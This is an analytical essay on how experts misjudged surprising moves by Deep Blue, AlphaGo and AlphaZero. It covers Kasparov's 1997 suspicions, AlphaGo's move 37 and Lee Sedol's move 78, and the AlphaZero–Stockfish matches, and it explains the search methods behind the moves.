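After the third game, on 6 May, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have been making moves for Deep Blue in game 2. He said he knew how computers played, and part of his argument was that the machine's play was inconsistent. It had found 37.Be4, which he thought only the best players in the world could find, yet it had missed an easy draw at the end of the same game.

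Schaeffer and Plaat reply that a single search explains both the bishop move and the missed draw. Deep Blue could search deep enough to see the consequences of the bishop move, but the draw lay a little beyond that depth. A human player may find a subtle positional move much harder than a series of checks, and Kasparov had assumed that anyone who could find the first would find the second easy. For a machine, the difficulty depends on how many half-moves away the consequences are.

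IBM handled the dispute badly. Kasparov complained in *Time* that he still had not received the complete printouts he requested, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* notes that IBM released the detailed logs only after retiring the machine. IBM also refused a rematch. Benjamin, replying to readers under Albert Silver's article, attributed this to indifference, writing that IBM had finished with chess. He said that IBM gave him copies of the logs in 1997 and that they show each move was the machine's first choice just before it was played. One reader objected that IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them.

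The objection has some force, since IBM supplied the logs itself and an independent demonstration would have been stronger evidence. But other evidence against human help doesn't depend on IBM's honesty. Crafty chose 37.Be4 on an ordinary computer, and three unrelated engines chose 36.axb5. The failures that Mader reported are weak evidence of cheating, because Fritz and Shredder scored positions by their own rules and could easily prefer another good move. Campbell said in 2005 that computers could by then reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played, and that people who found the moves suspicious did not understand what computers could do.

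### The resignation

Kasparov also missed the draw that Deep Blue had allowed. He was about to lose a bishop after 45.Ra6, and he resigned. The same day, someone posted a message headed "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!" to an internet chess group, according to the list of forum posts in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The idea was to give up the bishop and move the queen to e3, near White's king. The analysts thought that after 46.Qxd6 Re8, Black could draw by giving check forever.

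Kasparov's assistants, among them Frederic Friedel, waited until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch the next day before telling him that the position he had resigned was a draw. He thought for five minutes and then accepted that they were right. He later said that he had never resigned a drawn position before. In the documentary *Game Over*, the chess journalist Mig Greengard says that Deep Blue had allowed the draw on move 44, when it answered a check by moving its king to the wrong square.

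Many retellings overstate how certain it is that the position was a draw. Chess Programming Wiki calls it only "possibly drawn", and twenty pieces are far too many for any endgame database. The checks are also hard to calculate. In 2006 a reader in the discussion under *Deep Blue* on Chessgames.com pointed out that White's king can move around for some time before the checks repeat, and said that the best home programs of the day still needed far longer to find the draw than Deep Blue had in the game.

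It is uncertain why Kasparov resigned without looking further. He had been outplayed for the whole game and, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, wanted to avoid more humiliation. A contributor to the forum discussion suggests that he resigned partly because he overestimated how deeply Deep Blue could search, which would be the most plausible lasting effect of the bug. A player who believes his opponent sees everything has little reason to check whether it has missed a draw. If Kasparov believed this, he made an error that Yudkowsky's rule for interpreting surprises can lead to, by trusting a stronger player's move in a position where that player had slipped.

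### How two moves became one

Many accounts merge the rook move of game 1 with the quiet moves of game 2. Finley writes that Kasparov blamed his defeat on a single move, and that the bug produced this move. Depending on who tells the story, Finley adds, it was played at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second. TIME also suggests that the surprising move in game 2 was a random choice.

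Hsu's account rules this out, because Hoane had fixed the bug the night before game 2. The log for move 37 also shows an ordinary search that switched moves for a reason. Finley connects the bug with a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who told *Wired* in 2001 that the machine had made "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Seirawan cannot have meant 44...Rd1, because Deep Blue was hopelessly behind when it played that move. Albert Silver rightly connects the remark with game 2. Seirawan's description of a move that removes any hint of counterplay fits 37.Be4 best, though it could also fit the exchange that prepared it.

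The merged story, in which a champion loses because of a random number, may be popular because it is funnier. It misrepresents one of Deep Blue's best moves as an accident.

### Three draws and a knight sacrifice

The next three games were drawn, and experts misjudged at least two of them. In game 4, Kasparov reached an endgame that looked winning, and most predictions were that Deep Blue would lose, but it held the draw. In game 5, the commentators and several well-known grandmasters expected Kasparov to win. Deep Blue let his pawn advance, moved its pieces around his king and forced a draw by perpetual check. The score was level before the last game, on 11 May.

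Kasparov lost that game in 19 moves. He chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played against people, and on move 7 he attacked a white knight with a pawn (7...h6) before bringing out a bishop, which usually comes first. Deep Blue replied 8.Nxe6, giving up the knight for a pawn. Two moves later, a bishop check forced Kasparov to move his king, so he could no longer castle, the usual way to bring a king to safety.

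Most observers at the time took 7...h6 for a slip. The Independent called it a known trap and said that Kasparov had forgotten to move the bishop first. Schaeffer and Plaat also thought he had mixed up the order of two moves, citing the horror on his face. But in a 2018 interview quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, Kasparov said he knew that 7...h6 invited a strong sacrifice. He expected the knight to retreat because machines did not give up a piece for a pawn "without having a concrete outcome in sight". His look of horror fits either explanation. His own account calls for some caution, since he gave it 21 years later and a gamble is less embarrassing than a lapse of memory. Campbell treated the opening as a deliberate choice and a very poor one, since it required Kasparov to defend accurately move after move against a huge attack.

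If it was a gamble, Kasparov may have been right about the limits of Deep Blue's search but overlooked its opening book, a stored list of prepared moves that it played without searching. Lichess' *Kasparov's ruin* argues that Deep Blue could not have calculated the sacrifice through to a clear result. The book apparently contained the reply, which Kasparov inferred because the machine captured at once. Lichess also says the programmers had entered this exact line the day before, though it gives no source. Opening books were a normal part of every chess program, and grandmasters had helped choose the moves in this one. Kasparov had suspected human intervention in game 2, but here he seems to have considered only what the machine could calculate, and not the moves that people had legitimately chosen for it in advance.

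### Depth in a fault, a human hand in real strength

The two sides have moved closer together over the years. Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* reports that in a 2016 interview Kasparov took back his conclusions about game 2 after studying his own moves and the machine's. The next year he published *Deep Thinking*, a book about the match and machine intelligence written with Greengard, who had already told UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue had not needed to play great chess and that Kasparov had been "overthinking it". After Kasparov dropped the charge of human help, little remained in dispute about game 2 except how well the machine had played. Both sides had reasons to favor their own accounts, since the IBM team wanted to protect its reputation and Kasparov had to explain his defeat. His retraction deserves particular weight because it went against his own interest, which his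 account of game 6 did not.

Kasparov made both errors by comparing Deep Blue's moves with what he knew of commercial programs. The rook move in game 1 was worse than anything those programs would play, so he assumed there was a reason for it too deep for him to see. When Deep Blue played a bishop move in game 2 that was better than he thought they could manage, he suspected that a person had intervened. He gave too little weight to the true explanations, which were an ordinary bug in game 1 and an ordinary search on much faster hardware in game 2.

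Deep Blue's builders also misread its moves. Campbell recalls many times when a move upset the team so much that they assumed it was a bug, investigated at length, and found that anything else would have lost or made the position much worse. He explains that strong players dismiss most moves without noticing them, which works very well except in the rare cases when a dismissed move is the right one. A program that examines every move does not miss moves this way. Campbell says that as the machine improved, its strange moves were almost always good. By that reckoning, it was reasonable for Kasparov to assume the rook move was good, though he was wrong. In 2016, commentators on AlphaGo likewise could not tell whether its odd moves were errors.

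When a move looked wrong, Deep Blue's builders could tell whether it was a fault or a deep idea, because they could see which moves the machine had considered, how it had scored each one, and whether it had played the move it chose. If Hsu's account is right, these records for move 44 of game 1 would have shown that the machine selected one rook move and played another. The log for game 2 shows the bishop move overtaking the queen move at depth eleven. Kasparov could see only the moves, and a fault can look the same as a deep idea on the board.

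## 2016: AlphaGo, move 37 and move 78

In 2016, Lee Sedol and many of his colleagues judged AlphaGo by an earlier and weaker version, as most experts had done with Deep Blue in 1997. The only formal games they could study were five that AlphaGo had played in October 2015, five months before its match against Lee in Seoul.

### Forecasts from the October games

In October, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional ranked 2 dan on a scale that runs to 9. AlphaGo won 5–0, according to the DeepMind team's own paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). No program had ever beaten a professional without a handicap on the full board, and experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away. Fan did better in faster, informal games, which AlphaGo won 3–2, according to a University of Alberta course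 page.

Lee went through the games and, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, saw a strong program that still made visible errors and sometimes played timidly. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that other experts found errors too. Lee concluded that AlphaGo could beat a professional but not him, and said his only doubt was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

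AlphaGo played like a human, so it was natural to rank it like one. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, published in January 2016, the match referee Toby Manning said that someone playing through the games could not tell which side was the computer. Fan said that if nobody had told him AlphaGo was a computer, he might have taken it for a real person, a little strange but very strong. Jonathan Schaeffer, co-author of the 1997 account of Kasparov's defeat, would have bet on Lee and compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, had heard more about the program than most and gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver of DeepMind said only that the team would be very disappointed to lose.

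Lee Sedol's forecast was much bolder than it may sound. To have a 90% chance of winning 5–0 or 4–1, he would have needed about an 89% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of some 360 Elo points. A player with that lead would lose at least four games out of five about once in 1,500 matches, and Lee Sedol lost 4–1. That result is hardly evidence against Hajin Lee's estimate, because AlphaGo would have won at least four games 19% of the time even if the two sides had been exactly equal.

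AlphaGo kept training against itself after October, and nobody outside DeepMind could see how much stronger it had become. Even the October version was hard to rate from its moves. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so a professional who measures mistakes in points would count many of its safe moves as errors. It also made real errors. Go Magic reports that modern engines rate Fan's play above AlphaGo's in parts of the middle game.

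Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote after the match that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team. Some professionals stayed confident even after the match began. The day after the first game, an article on the Chinese news site Sina, listed by the University of British Columbia, quoted Ke Jie, China's leading player, as giving himself a 60–70% chance against AlphaGo. He lost all three games to a later version in 2017.

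The first game also showed that experts could misjudge who was ahead. Commentators described the position as comfortable for Lee, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) described the players in its match log as neck and neck throughout. Go Magic says modern engines put AlphaGo comfortably ahead from very early in the game.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on 10 March. Move 37, its 19th stone, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the right edge, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth.

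Players learn early that territory is easiest to secure near the edge. They normally use a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line. The defender can extend along that line, securing about two points beneath each new stone, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. On the fourth line, the defender gets about three points per stone, and traditional teaching held that no wall was worth that much. Kenneth Regan, whose models of chess players appeared earlier, writes in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that move 37 first struck him as a beginner's move that let White make the whole right side solid.

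Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, was commentating in English with Chris Garlock of the *American Go E-Journal*. Redmond called move 37 very surprising, and Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator said they might be seeing an original move and checked his screens in case of an error. Checking made sense because a person relayed the moves. Aja Huang of DeepMind placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Lee's replies, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

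Lee left his chair while his clock was running. Regan says Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before answering. Regan had expected him to firm up the right side, but Lee didn't because he felt he had to defend further north.

Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since his defeat, also found the move odd at first. He said that he had never seen a human play it, but that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. He began calling it beautiful. Unlike the other observers, Fan had spent months playing against AlphaGo. His quick change of mind suggests that familiarity with an engine helps in judging its moves, though it doesn't show that he could have predicted this one.

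Some observers could soon explain part of the idea. In *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), posted the same day, Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, connected it with three earlier odd moves. At move 13 AlphaGo had played at the top before making an extension at the bottom that professionals always make first. At move 15 it had threatened to cut White's stones apart much earlier than usual, and at move 29 it had added another stone there. Kierulf wrote that the shoulder hit made these moves work together and that Black ended up with ten points in the area. His explanation is more useful than praise because readers can check it against specific stones. But he already knew that AlphaGo had won when he wrote it, and nobody at the time asked players to find the same idea in a new position.

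Knowing the result probably affected other verdicts too. A contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about move 37* described how commentators went from suspecting a misclick, to admitting they did not understand the move, to saying it was known to be bad, to grudging acceptance. He thought viewers were watching experts lose their usual rules of thumb and learning little about Go. A participant in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but did not know whether it was move 37.

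Many retellings, including ITPro's tenth-anniversary piece *'A definitive preview of the AI era'*, credit move 37 with winning the game. Experts at the time disagreed about why Lee lost. The Korean 9-dan Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had only a minute for each move. According to the forum thread, Myungwan Kim, another 9-dan, thought Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a fight at the top. Regan cites an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, but Lee said he had never felt he was leading. On this evidence, the move was good but probably did not decide the game.

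### What "one in ten thousand" means

DeepMind's best-known statistic about move 37 is a probability of about 0.0001, which is the AlphaGo policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to choose that move in that position. Silver and colleagues trained the network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the move a person had played. On positions held back from training, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

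Google originally wrote, accurately, that the move had a one in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". The Google DeepMind website later shortened this to a chance "of being used", which can give the impression that AlphaGo nearly missed the move or found it by luck. The number was not AlphaGo's chance of choosing the move or of winning afterwards.

About 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked that point roughly 30 times as often as the network's estimate for a human player. The network was trained only to copy people, so the low estimate meant that people avoid such moves, not that the moves were bad. The estimate of one in 10,000 is also less precise than it looks, because the network was trained on games from a public server, not specifically those of top professionals, and nobody could check so small a probability without a very large number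 of similar positions.

It also refers to one particular move, and a game offers many chances for something equally improbable. If 200 moves in each position have a probability of 0.0001 each, a human has a 2% chance of playing one of them on any given turn, and should play about two in a game of 90 turns. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move by choosing at random, but that it is creative only if it also works.

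### How search can promote an improbable move

AlphaGo's policy network only suggested moves for the search to explore. DeepMind trained a second copy of it by self-play, rewarding wins instead of imitation, and used games between copies of this stronger player to train the value network. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end by a much cruder policy. This selective search evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

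On each pass through a position, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value of the positions reached so far through the move, and *P* is the policy network's probability for it. *N* is the number of passes through the current position, *n* is the number of those that followed the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The second term is a bonus that grows with *P* and shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

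An invented example shows how AlphaGo can choose an improbable move. AlphaGo counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a *Q* of 0.10 means a 55% chance of winning. In the example, an ordinary move has a policy probability of 0.5 and a value of 0.10, while a strange move has a probability of 0.0001 but a value of 0.20, or a 60% chance of winning. The example sets *c* at 5, starts unvisited moves with a *Q* of 0, and ignores all other moves.

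After 10,000 passes, all through the ordinary move, that move scores 0.125. The strange move scores 0.05, all of it from its bonus. With further passes, the ordinary move's bonus shrinks while the strange move's grows, because *N* increases and the strange move's count stays at zero. The search doesn't try the strange move until the two scores meet at about 0.111, after some 49,500 passes.

If the first look returns 0.20, the strange move's score jumps to about 0.26 and every later pass goes through it. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, and the strange move needs another 49,500 passes to overtake the ordinary one. If the search stopped after 80,000 passes, AlphaGo would play the ordinary move even though the search had found the better one.

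Now suppose the strange move looks bad at first because its point becomes clear only several moves later, and the first look returns −0.10. The search would not try it again until about 660,000 passes. The search will therefore find a good but strange move only if it runs long enough and the value network quickly rates the move highly.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, applies similar reasoning to the real move. Its estimated value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. The rollout policy had also learned from human games, so the high value probably came from the value network, and so from self-play. Bailey adds that another training run might never have explored such moves, and that nothing in DeepMind's paper seems to guarantee that the search evaluates every legal move. The growing bonus in the formula would eventually make the search try any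 move, but AlphaGo had only a minute or two to search.

Fan later told Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo's decisions were "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That is misleading about this version, because its search used a policy network trained on human games. DeepMind had found that the search worked better with this network than with the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people choose a wider variety of promising moves. The search therefore initially favored moves that people were likely to play, and AlphaGo played move 37 because its evaluations outweighed that bias.

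### Move 78 and the eight moves after it

By 13 March Lee had lost three games and the match. In game 4 he played White and took territory early while AlphaGo built a large area of influence. He planned to invade that area late. Redmond thought Lee had been trying this strategy since game 2 without success, as Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. Go Magic puts AlphaGo's lead in the middle game at about ten points, a large margin between professionals.

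Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, at L11 near the centre. It targeted several weaknesses in Black's position at once. Google says that AlphaGo gave this move, too, a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied at K10. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that this reply, move 79, was the mistake, but that the program did not detect the problem until around move 87 (WGBH, *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016; The Verge Today, *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*). Until then, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high although its position had become much worse.

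The search formula may explain why the wedge caused so much trouble. While choosing its earlier moves, AlphaGo would have spent very few passes on lines containing such an unlikely reply. Once the stone was on the board, its low probability no longer mattered, but the program had little earlier analysis to reuse. Uberdude makes this argument in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion started by apetresc (2016). Another contributor, yoyoma, pointed to a chart showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, when a human player would probably have stopped to look for what he had missed. But yoyoma doubted that more time would have helped. If AlphaGo's estimate dropped only at move 87, the trouble at move 79 was probably too deep in the search to find.

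When the estimate finally fell, AlphaGo played a series of weak moves. A program that ignores the margin gains nothing by losing narrowly, so if every sensible move seems to lose, it may choose a threat that works only when the opponent fails to answer it, even if the threat loses points. AlphaGo's rollouts could have made such threats look better than they were, because the crude policy sometimes overlooked obvious replies. This explanation is likely, but DeepMind did not confirm it in its public comments at the time. Lee answered accurately, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

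### Error or depth?

AlphaGo's strange moves had turned out well in the first three games, so commentators were slow to call the ones in game 4 errors. The Verge Today describes them wondering whether the moves were mistakes or another unusual strategy that would help AlphaGo later. Kasparov had mistaken the result of a bug for deep strategy in 1997, with much less evidence that his opponent's odd moves were good. The commentators had seen AlphaGo's odd moves succeed several times that week, but they were now giving it the benefit of the doubt in the kind of position where it was unreliable.

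Experts also disagreed about a human's move, Lee's wedge. Gu Li reportedly called it divine, and Redmond told Google after the game that it was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win. But Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, commentating for the American Go Association, could not make it work if Black answered correctly. Solomon argued in the same forum discussion that the correct answer was L10, next to the point AlphaGo chose. He had found videos of Gu Li and Ke Jie going over the wedge without considering L10. An Younggil, another professional, said he had not seen that reply while watching. This puzzled Uberdude, a strong amateur, whose first instinct had been to threaten to capture the wedge from above, and whose second had been to do so from below, at L10. A reader replied that An might have noticed the move and dismissed it.

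Redmond kept studying the game and by the next day was convinced that the wedge did not work. He had reviewed the key points with senior members of the DeepMind team on the night of the game and again at breakfast, and they were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake. They knew more than the spectators because the program's evaluations showed roughly when things had gone wrong. But those evaluations came from a network with no written rules, so they did not show why it had misjudged the position. Deep Blue's designers had an easier job because they had a log of its search and had written its scoring rules themselves.

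At the press conference, Hassabis praised the wedge and said less than he had earlier about move 79 being a mistake. Yoyoma took this for good public relations. "Lee found a winning move" and "AlphaGo failed to refute a losing one" both fit the facts, but they are different claims about how well each side played.

After game 4, the Korean 9-dan Song Taegon thought that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and predicted a much closer last game. During that game, commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, and Lee resigned after 280 moves. AlphaGo's move 48 again confused commentators. Redmond compared it to the error in game 4, while Google wrote in its log that the move looked like a mistake but could have been an effective new idea. Song was right that the game would be close, but one close game is weak evidence that Lee had learned to predict AlphaGo.

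### What later engines say about the two moves

Stronger programs have since examined both positions. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, a free engine much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have played one more move elsewhere first and then, after the reply, the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the idea was sound, although AlphaGo may have played it slightly too early. The note gives no winning chances, so it does not show how much better the move was than the alternatives professionals expected.

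Later analysis has been less favorable to move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) says that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead, and Go Magic likewise says that Black was still winning comfortably after the wedge. Redmond, Kim and Hajin Lee had reached much the same conclusion within a day, without any engine as strong as KataGo.

An amateur's experiment with Leela Zero, another free engine, is harder to interpret. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero for analysis* used an early and fairly small network. Before the wedge, Leela Zero gave Black a winning chance of more than 80%, and its search never tried the wedge, at L11, in about five million passes. When the amateur played the move for White, Leela Zero gave the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, where it chose a different point. He then let it play both sides from there, and White lost.

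He took the outcome as a sign that the move may not have been so good. But Leela Zero, like AlphaGo, had missed the reply at L10, so the test shows what happened after an inferior answer. If Leela Zero's play from move 83 was sound, AlphaGo could have recovered even from its mistake at move 79, and it lost because of its later errors. The test is weak evidence for that, though, because Leela Zero shared AlphaGo's blind spot and might also have missed White's best moves.

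Move 37 can fairly be called brilliant if that means a strong move that almost no human would have played. Move 78 was brilliant only in a more practical sense, because a losing player's best choice can be a move that fails against the right answer but makes that answer hard to find. Solomon at first called move 78 a bluff, then withdrew this as disrespectful to Lee, because everyone seemed to agree that White had nothing better.

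Suppose ordinary moves gave Lee a 10% chance of winning, while the wedge gave him 5% if AlphaGo replied correctly and 90% if it didn't. The wedge was then the better choice as long as AlphaGo had more than a 6% chance of replying wrongly. KataGo's evaluation cannot settle whether Lee was right to take that risk, because it assumes that Black answers as well as KataGo would.

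## 2017 and 2018: AlphaZero and play learned without human games

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 began each search with the moves people were most likely to play. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had programs that learned Go and chess entirely from self-play, starting with random moves. Any human idea that appeared in their play was therefore independent evidence that the idea was good. Yet some of the moves that most shocked Go professionals came from an intermediate version of AlphaGo whose training had begun with human games.

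### Sixty wins by an unknown player

In late December 2016, an unknown player began beating professionals on Asian Go servers, first under the name Magister and then as Master. It won 30 games in a row on one site, including four against Park Junghwan and two against Ke Jie, and then 30 more on another, according to the American Go E-Journal. In early January, Demis Hassabis revealed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. 9to5Google mentions another game, which was tied because the human player's connection failed.

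A player with a lead of about 510 Elo points has a 95% chance of winning each game, and would win 60 in a row less than one time in twenty. Master's lead was therefore probably larger than that, at least at the speed of these games. The games were accelerated, according to Gizmodo, and playing fast probably hurts people more than programs.

The secrecy made the games an accidental blind test, because Master's first opponents could judge its moves without knowing that a program had chosen them. But nobody collected their judgments of individual moves, and Master's unbroken wins soon made people suspect that it was AlphaGo.

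In May 2017 the same version played Ke Jie in Wuzhen and won all three games. Ke lost the first by only half a point, but the game wasn't close, because AlphaGo gave up points freely when it was ahead. The result was easy to predict by then, since Ke had already lost to this version online and DeepMind had estimated that it was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee.

The Wuzhen event also included pair games, in which Gu Li and Lian Xiao each teamed with a copy of AlphaGo and alternated moves with it. A partner has to guess what the other will do next, so these games could have tested move prediction directly. The American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* reports general agreement between the partners and occasional surprises, but gives no count of either.

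### The early 3-3 invasion

Go players often open with a stone on a 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from two edges of the board. The opponent can take the corner by playing on the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. In the standard sequence, or joseki, the invader gets a small, safe territory, and the other player gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Professionals thought this was a bad trade for the invader early in the game, when a wall has the most open space to influence.

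Michael Redmond, quoted in the American Go E-Journal, said that Master made an early 3-3 invasion in only two of its 60 online games, but called this "shocking" because professionals all knew the move should be bad. The invasion appeared about 40 times in a later set of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself.

Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the invasion was in every textbook, but AlphaGo played it earlier and left out the last few exchanges of the standard sequence. Those exchanges make the corner completely safe but also strengthen the opponent's wall. Without them, the opponent gets only moderate influence. The corner stays slightly unsettled, but the invader can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later.

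In a stranger example from the same article, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, for about four points of territory. According to a Go proverb, there is only defeat on the second line. But the six stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from above and below until it had a winning lead.

361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, a Go analyst's page, ranks the neglected 3-3 invasion as the biggest blind spot in human Go. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, DeepMind's commentary on the self-play games, the commentators suggest that such blind spots arise because players reject moves that clash with their training or might make others laugh. They say AlphaGo lacks this "human prejudice". But Baker and Fan point out that AlphaGo had originally trained on human games and usually played modern joseki. Enough self-play could evidently overcome a human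 habit even in a network that had started with it.

### Starting from random moves

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) wrote that it wanted such a program because human knowledge in some fields is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

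AlphaZero followed in December and applied a more general form of the method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A single network gives both a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result. After each self-play game the training procedure knows the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the share *π* of the search's visits that each move received. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out, it then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

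loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term grows when the network's prediction of the winner is less accurate, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ more from the search's choices. The third term keeps the parameters small, and none of the three depends on whether people would play a given move.

Removing the human starting point also changes which moves the search examines early in training. The invented example in the section on AlphaGo had a strong but strange move with a probability of 0.0001, and the search didn't look at it for about 49,500 passes. An untrained network gives all moves roughly equal probabilities. With 325 empty points, the search would begin trying new moves after about 45 passes. If the other moves turned out badly, it would reach the strange move within 400 passes. A good result would then raise the move's probability in the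 next round of training.

### Two matches against Stockfish

DeepMind's 2017 preprint reported that AlphaZero won a 100-game chess match against Stockfish without losing a game. Stockfish was the 2016 computer champion and already far stronger than any person. At that time it scored positions with hand-tuned rules, as Deep Blue had. It searched tens of millions of positions a second, while AlphaZero searched fewer than a hundred thousand.

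Stockfish's supporters objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, said the result was not particularly meaningful in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Each program had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for spotting critical moments and spending extra time on them. A critic quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) added that most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. Romstad also complained that the version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested.

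Another complaint was about the size of the hash table, the memory where an engine stores results for positions it has already searched. ChessBase reported 32 megabytes, which would have severely handicapped the engine, but the table was one gigabyte according to the preprint.

DeepMind ran a longer match for the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish's settings now followed those of the 2016 computer championship, and the Chess Programming Wiki lists them in detail.

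| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Equivalent Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

The last row comes from applying the Elo formula to the scores. AlphaZero's measured lead was about half as large in the second match, so the critics were probably partly right about the conditions. AlphaZero still won clearly, and it also won by large margins against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. It is hard to say whether the hardware was equal. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish cannot use, so DeepMind ran each program on the hardware its programmers had designed it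 for.

### A queen shut in the corner

Engines had been beating people for years, so most chess players cared less about the result than about the games. One of AlphaZero's wins with White in the 2017 match shows several features that commentators came to associate with its play.

AlphaZero gave up a pawn on move 6, a sacrifice grandmasters had already tried in that opening. In return, it brought its pieces out quickly. By move 29 it had rooks on d6 and f6, deep in Black's half of the board, where they blocked two of Black's pawns and cramped the pieces behind them.

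It then advanced its h-pawn, on the edge of the board beside its king, to h4, h5 and h6. On h6 the pawn guarded g7, a square next to Black's king on g8. Black's queen captured a second pawn in the centre on move 44. After a rook attacked it, the queen retreated to h8, in the corner beside Black's king.

AlphaZero next gave up a rook for a knight (47.Rxc5) and put its remaining rook on f6, blocking the black queen's only way out. By the usual count of pieces, Black was well ahead, with two extra pawns and a rook against White's bishop. But Black's queen couldn't leave the corner without being lost, so only White had a queen to use on the rest of the board. On move 56 Black gave up the queen for the rook on f6, and the game ended a few moves later.

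A club player can follow this explanation because it uses familiar ideas. For example, José Raúl Capablanca won a famous game in 1919 by shutting an enemy bishop out of play and fighting with an extra piece elsewhere. But a player who knew this idea could not have told at move 6, or even at move 31, that it would work here.

The *Science* paper shows how AlphaZero's search developed for one move of another game by listing the most visited lines after 100 passes, 1,000 passes and so on up to a million. The search explored pushing one pawn (30.c6) before AlphaZero pushed another (30.d5). Readers can see which lines the search explored and what value it gave each one but, as with AlphaGo, not why one line scored higher.

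### Was it alien?

The experts who studied AlphaZero's chess most closely found it easier to describe than "alien", the word Hassabis and other admirers used, would suggest. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). In *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), Sadler compares the experience to discovering the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. He says that AlphaZero's pieces swarm around the enemy king, and that it keeps its own pieces mobile while restricting its opponent's. It would also give up material early for gains that came much later. Sadler found that older engines could drift in positions with nothing concrete to calculate, whereas AlphaZero showed a "very human sense of consistent purpose".

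Sadler's phrase recalls the "very human sense of danger" that Kasparov saw in one of Deep Blue's moves in 1997. The machine's log showed that an ordinary search had narrowly preferred that move. Both phrases describe how moves look to an expert. Sadler had far more games to go on than Kasparov, but he too was inferring a purpose from moves.

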